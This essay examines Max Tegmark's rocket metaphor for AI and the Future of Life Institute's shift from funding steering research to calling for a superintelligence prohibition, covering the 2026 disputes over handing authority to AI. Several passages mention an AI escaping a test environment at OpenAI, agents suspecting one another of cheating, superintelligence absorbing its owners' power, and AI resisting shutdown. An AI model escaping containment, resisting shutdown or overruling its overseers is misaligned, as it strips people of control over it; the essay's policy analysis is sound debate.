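Tegmark suggests that people might not have to agree on a destination. Some want a pious society with strict rules and others want the Burning Man festival all year round. He said at TED that friendly AI could build both and let everyone choose where to live. This would resolve many disagreements, particularly those that arise from differences in taste or from scarcity.

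It works less well for disagreements about how other people should live. The benevolent dictator in the book runs a system much like this, with separate sectors for interests such as religion, art, parties and wildlife. Everyone must obey a few universal rules, including bans on weapons and on rival superintelligences, and each sector adds its own. If two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality, the AI lets them choose between prison and permanent exile. Some residents hate what goes on in other sectors and fear that their children will move there. Somebody had to decide that local rules may go that far, and "we" have never agreed on that kind of decision.

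### Keeping the options open

Perhaps nobody should choose a final destination yet. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential risks and then begin a *long reflection*, a long period, perhaps centuries, spent working out what kind of future would be best. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Earlier generations were confident about values that now look terrible, and the present generation is probably making its own mistakes. If people use powerful AI to make today's values permanent, those mistakes may be impossible to correct.

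Postponing the choice fits Tegmark's evidence better than his own conclusion does. If thoughtful people can't agree on any of his twelve futures, it is sensible to avoid committing to one. The asteroid argument also looks weaker, since a few centuries of thinking would add little risk from natural disasters. During that delay, however, people would go on dying of diseases that a good AI might have cured.

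Waiting also takes steering. Somebody has to prevent war, tyranny and a race to superintelligence while everyone else thinks, and the institutions that do this could become permanent themselves. MacAskill acknowledges the paradox that people may have to lock in some institutions to stop anyone locking in much more. The Apollo 11 crew also waited, circling the Earth and checking the spacecraft before they fired the engine for the Moon. But they already had a destination, and no other crew was trying to get there first.

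Keeping options open takes more than survival, because a world could escape extinction and still drift into a permanently mediocre future. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill separates avoiding catastrophes such as extinction from making the future go better, and he includes work on AI rights and collective decision-making in the second category.

### AI as a new species

Unlike a rocket, an AGI might care where it goes, a point Tegmark himself now emphasizes. In an October 2026 interview with the cosmologist Brian Keating, he said that people should think of superintelligent AI as a new species and not just a tool, according to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026). He defined a species as something that can preserve its complexity and copy itself, and noted that AI can already do the latter. Smarter robots could eventually clear land,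 build factories and make more robots.

He then asked whether humans would still be in charge and, if not, why they should agree to that. He said people keep horses because they find them useful or like them, but kill ants that get in the way. If robots wanted to cover California with data centres, people who defended their houses would be in the way too.

The definition is too broad, because it also covers an ordinary computer virus, which copies itself and preserves its structure but which nobody regards as humanity's equal. AI agents also still depend on chips and power stations that people run. The behaviour of today's systems is open to interpretation too. Tegmark cited a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents cooperated, suspected one another of cheating and quarrelled. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2026) recounts in *Etzioni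 on AI* that he and Tegmark held a debate the same month, where they disagreed over whether an AI's escape from a test environment at OpenAI that summer was a case of rogue AI or human error. They agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need.

Tegmark's worry doesn't depend on the word "species", though. It applies to any system that pursues its own goals more effectively than people pursue theirs. The rocket metaphor no longer fits such a system, because the AI can overrule the people who choose the destination. If the AI is conscious, it may also deserve a say. Tegmark had this problem in 2018, when he compared AI to a rocket and a few minutes later worried about enslaving it. One way to keep the metaphor is to build only AI that remains a tool, which he later came to prefer.

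### The November 2026 dispute

AI companies are now publicly arguing about where AI should take us. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The argument is that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and the same could apply to medicine or preventing disasters. Refusing to hand over control would then lead to more deaths.

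Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei told the *New York Times* that people will want to hand decisions to AI where lives or safety are at stake. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using criteria derived from human values. But he has said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge, even where they make worse decisions. An old Anthropic slide described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", a phrase that combines Tegmark's benevolent dictator with his enslaved god.

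Rivals objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*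 (2026). Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

In public, then, all three executives oppose letting AI govern. Amodei's distinction and the self-driving argument both work for cars and cancer drugs, because nearly everyone agrees on what a safe journey is. The argument doesn't extend to dividing up an economy, because people disagree about the goal and accident statistics can't settle that disagreement. An AI that divided up an economy would be governing, even if it derived its criteria from human values.

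Harder cases lie in between. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could lose that understanding by handing AI one task after another, each for sensible reasons, while still holding elections.

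## What the metaphor asks of policy

At first, the only policy Tegmark and FLI drew from the rocket metaphor was to improve the steering. In July 2015 FLI chose 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. The money came from Musk's $10 million donation and $1.2 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, according to Business Insider's *We now know how Elon Musk's $10 million donation will help*. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists some of the projects, including three on machines that learn what people prefer by watching them and one on AI that explains its decisions. FLI's announcement used Tallinn's rocket to explain why such research mattered, and none of the projects it highlighted was about slowing AI down.

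Musk had doubts about this approach before he paid for it. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark recalls that Musk worried safety research might give a false sense of security and let reckless developers press on. Something like this did happen later, since better steering can make a bigger engine more attractive to build. Safety researchers helped develop ways of training AI on human feedback, and the same methods made chatbots pleasant enough to sell to millions of people.

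The Future of Life Institute (FLI) next looked for rules that the field could agree on. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how FLI compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage AI, then gathered leaders from universities and industry at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The meeting produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of the attendees. At TED, Tegmark picked out three of them: avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, reduce the inequality that AI causes, and invest much more in safety research.

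The first of these is a brake on only one use of AI. Under other Asilomar principles, AI that improves itself should be subject to strict controls, and superintelligence should benefit everyone. These principles don't rule out building either. This is unsurprising, because the 90 percent rule let a small minority block any principle, and many of the participants were developing AI.

The 2018 rocket has an engine, a steering system and a destination, but no brake. Tegmark wanted to win the wisdom race by making wisdom grow faster, and he had dismissed the option of staying with existing technology.

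### A race with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows why a brake could matter. Suppose the power of AI starts at 1 and doubles every year, while the amount people can steer safely starts at 4 and grows by 2 a year. After three years power is 8 and people can safely steer 10, but after four years power is 16 and they can safely steer only 12.

| Policy | When power overtakes steering |
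| --- | --- |
| No change | After about 3.5 years |
| Pause power for six months before it overtakes | After about 4 years |
| Double the growth of steering to 4 a year | After about 4.5 years |
| Slow power to one doubling every two years | After about 9 years |

Halving the rate at which AI's power grows gives people far more time than doubling the rate of progress on steering. Either change doubles the progress on steering for each doubling of power, but slower growth also makes each doubling take twice as long.

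The result depends on the assumed growth curves. If steerable power also doubled every year, power would never catch up and nobody would need to slow down. The example also assumes that work on steering continues at full speed while power grows more slowly. If researchers need stronger models to make progress on steering, a slowdown holds them back too. With both at half speed, power overtakes steerable power after about seven years, at the same level as before. The automated researchers at Anthropic are some evidence for this worry, since a more capable model can do more of the safety work. Nobody can measure how much power people can safely steer, so a real developer wouldn't know when power was about to exceed that limit.

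### From a pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first called for a general pause on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If they didn't agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

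The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It did not call for a halt to other AI research, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that systems already on the market could stay in use. No major lab paused, and Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

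A six-month pause was too short to solve value alignment, so the letter makes more sense as an attempt to get labs to agree on anything at all. If a short pause had worked, it would have shown that a longer one was possible.

Later in 2023 Tegmark returned to TED and said that things had gone even worse than he had warned in his 2018 talk. He hadn't expected governments to let AI companies get so far without meaningful regulation. His main proposal was still about steering, through AI that people could prove safe. But he ended with Icarus instead of Apollo. Icarus had good wings and a father who told him where to fly, but he died because he flew too high. Tegmark urged people to enjoy their new wings without trying to fly to the sun.

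In *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), Tegmark proposed stopping at *tool AI*, which he defined as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He wanted countries to go "full steam ahead" with tools that meet national safety standards, as drugs and aircraft must. Under his proposal, companies could not deploy AGI until they had shown, with numbers, that they could control it. For systems that might be uncontrollable, he thought the standards should also cover development, as they do for research that could cause a pandemic.

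A company can develop a drug and test it on volunteers before it applies for approval, and the harm from a bad drug is confined to the trial. But an AI that can escape its developers may do damage while it is still being tested.

Tegmark's demand for numbers is harder to satisfy. He cites failure rates below 0.0001 percent, per hour for jet engines and per year for nuclear meltdowns. Engineers can trust the jet figure because jets have flown for many millions of hours, experience he says people can't safely gather with AGI. The reactor figure is a calculation about good designs. At least five commercial reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000, which is roughly 250 times the 0.0001 percent figure. A developer's first estimate for AGI could be wrong by at least as much.

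The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that this "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement has no time limit and covers only superintelligence. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban. Another, Stuart Russell, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

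Both descriptions are defensible, because the statement would prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met, the first about steering and the second at least partly about the destination. FLI therefore wanted the engine to stop growing at a certain point until the steering and destination were ready, whereas it had earlier asked people to improve the steering while the engine grew. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how anyone would enforce the prohibition.

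*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the prohibition as one of 33 principles. It slightly weakens the first condition, since scientists need only agree that superintelligence "can be done" safely, not that it will be. It is stricter elsewhere, requiring an off switch for powerful systems and banning the design of AI that replicates itself, improves itself autonomously, resists shutdown or controls weapons of mass destruction. In 2017 the Asilomar attendees had asked only for strict controls on self-improvement.

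The declaration also calls for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, and it rejects legal personhood for AI. Its supporters include trade unions, evangelical leaders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Hardin (2026) reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that FLI was also starting an advertising campaign of up to $8 million, more than it gave its 37 research teams in 2015. FLI still describes its work as steering transformative technology.

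Some people in AI safety never made this change. Tegmark has complained that the field is increasingly splitting into two camps, one of which wants to "race to superintelligence safely". That camp's view is closer to his 2018 rocket metaphor than his own view is now.

### If one country stops

The most common argument against stopping is that others won't stop. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and use its lead to deter them and to offer them a share of the benefits.

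Tegmark replied in *The Hopium Wars* that this would start a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if nobody can control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either builds it. He expects China to race if the United States does, and both to cut corners. A country that understood the danger would hold back for its own sake, just as countries regulate drugs without waiting for a treaty. The United States and China could then press everyone else to do the same.

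The argument is sound if both governments believe they would lose control. If one of them thinks it has a decent chance of staying in control, it is in an ordinary arms race and has a reason to compete. A reader of the essay pointed out that the winning move is therefore to reach an agreement, which is hard with so many parties. Another thought the real disagreement was over which is worse, losing control to machines or living permanently under an authoritarian government. Someone who fears authoritarian rule more might accept a lot of risk to beat China.

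Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI and now runs it, challenges a motive for building superintelligence. In *Control Inversion* (2025) he argues that it would absorb power rather than grant it to its builders. He compares the people in charge to a chief executive whose company runs far too fast to follow. The executive still signs the documents, but the staff have to make nearly every decision, and they decide what to report.

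Aguirre's argument is plausible for a system that outthinks its owners at everything. Executives control companies full of people who know more than they do, but those employees think at about the same speed as their boss and can be imprisoned if they break the law. The argument is less helpful for weaker systems, which clearly give their owners power. A government could accept everything he says about superintelligence and still want to get as close to it as possible before stopping, without knowing exactly where superintelligence begins.

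Enforcement is another problem. At a *New York Times* DealBook panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in training the most advanced models. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, answered that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Tegmark had made nearly the same objection with the 1984 future in *Life 3.0*.

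His best answer is that a ban on superintelligence could be much narrower. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres and advanced chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors could watch those and leave most computers alone. If researchers find ways to train dangerous systems with less computing power, this will get harder, and a narrow inspection regime could fail or grow into the one Hodak fears.

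Governments and companies have moved towards slowing AI development this year, though mostly in words. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In September Amodei asked the leading labs to slow down. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Sam Altman and Musk quickly backed him and the White House pushed back, but doubts that Amodei meant the plan to work. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, then said that the United States would propose a system for warning China about AI incidents, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026). A warning system wouldn't slow development, but letting inspectors from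 rival countries verify a slowdown would require at least as much trust.

### What people would give up

Stopping also has a downside, because a well-controlled superintelligence might cure diseases that kill millions of people every year. Tegmark thinks tool AI can deliver nearly all of these benefits. In his 2024 essay he cites AI that predicts protein structures, work that earned a Nobel Prize, and self-driving cars, which could prevent road deaths. He adds that AGI would be worth waiting a couple of decades for. At the Web Summit conference the next month, he compared AGI's defenders to someone who says society can't have vaccines without also permitting human cloning, according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024).

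The comparison works where people can separate the useful product from the dangerous one, as vaccine makers can because they don't need cloning. But a general AI system that is good at biology may be useful partly because it is also good at programming, planning and reading papers. Tegmark's definition of a tool requires control, so it doesn't settle which systems count as tools. Anthropic's automated researchers were probably tools by his definition, even though they were doing research on AI, because they pursued a goal that people had set and people could stop them.

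In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposed a more usable limit. He is most worried about systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would allow AI that is strong in only one or two of these, such as a protein predictor, which is intelligent but narrow and doesn't act on its own. This limit helps regulators, but they would still have to decide how much autonomy is too much, and companies have a financial incentive to build agents that need less supervision.

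It is hard to say how much people would lose by waiting for AGI. If tools can do 95 percent of what AGI could do, a delay would protect against the danger while giving up little. But if tools can do only half, a delay of twenty years could lead to very many deaths, and only the size of the danger could justify it.

### Whether the danger is real

Many people doubt that the danger is large enough to justify slowing AI development. In Lehmann's interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026), Kaplan discusses what this year's incidents with rogue agents did and didn't show, and where he thinks the real risks lie. The R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026) compares the fear of AI with failed prophecies such as the supposed Mayan apocalypse of 2012.

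Failed predictions of doom are a good reason to distrust the people who make them, but they are weaker evidence about any particular danger, because nobody would be left to record a prediction of extinction that came true. The warnings about AI also include a mechanism that people can examine, and some come from the people building AI. Tegmark expects sceptics to say that those people are just selling their product. He replies that this can't explain why academics share the fear, or why employees risk their stock options by speaking out. He answers the objection that machines can't have goals by arguing that nobody chased by a heat-seeking missile would care whether it has goals in the human sense.

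Oren Etzioni and Tegmark once sounded much alike. In a joint interview with the radio station KUOW, Etzioni said that people were too afraid of AI, and Tegmark wanted more attention to the upside. By Etzioni's account, they disagreed in their October 2026 debate about whether to blame the AI or its operators for the escape at OpenAI, but they still agreed that companies can't regulate themselves.

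The disagreement matters for policy because human error calls for better containment, while a rogue AI may call for a halt. But the two explanations can both be true, and if a person's mistake gave the AI an opening, it still matters that the AI used it. A safety plan for superintelligence that works only when nobody makes a mistake is a bad plan, as the Apollo 1 fire showed with much simpler machinery.

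### Ships have anchors

Some metaphors make it easier to think about holding back. In *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, compares the world to a ship. Rowing means moving forward faster, for example through economic growth and new technology. Steering means trying to reach a better place than the one the ship is heading for. Anchoring means keeping the ship where it is. Equity means treating the people on board more fairly, and mutiny means challenging whoever runs the ship.

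In Karnofsky's ship metaphor, FLI's 2015 grants were steering, and the 2025 statement is an anchor that people may lift on two conditions. The 2026 declaration also covers equity, since it asks that people share AI's benefits broadly. Leonardo Impett's complaint about wealthy industrialists would be a case for mutiny. Tegmark's rocket has no obvious place for anchoring, equity or mutiny. Unlike a ship at anchor, a rocket that loses its engine soon after launch falls, so his metaphor also makes stopping look dangerous.

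The rocket metaphor leaves room for a pause, because a launch can be delayed. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA flew no astronauts for 20 months while it redesigned the capsule, but it kept testing rockets without crews. Tegmark now wants a similar pause for AI, during which work on AI tools would continue, as the uncrewed flights did. He used Apollo as his example in 2018 and could have included a pause in the metaphor then.

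It is unclear how much the choice of metaphor affects what governments do. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law, collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors and Why They Matter for Policy* (2023). He argues that metaphors can shape policy at several stages, from what inventors build to how judges apply old laws to new technology, and he describes disputes over the internet in which the choice of analogy influenced the rules. These cases are good evidence that analogies can matter, especially in court, where a judge must decide which existing law fits, but they don't show how a slogan from a TED talk affects legislation. FLI's history suggests that the effect may be modest, since it went from funding research to demanding a prohibition while still describing its mission with the word "steer".
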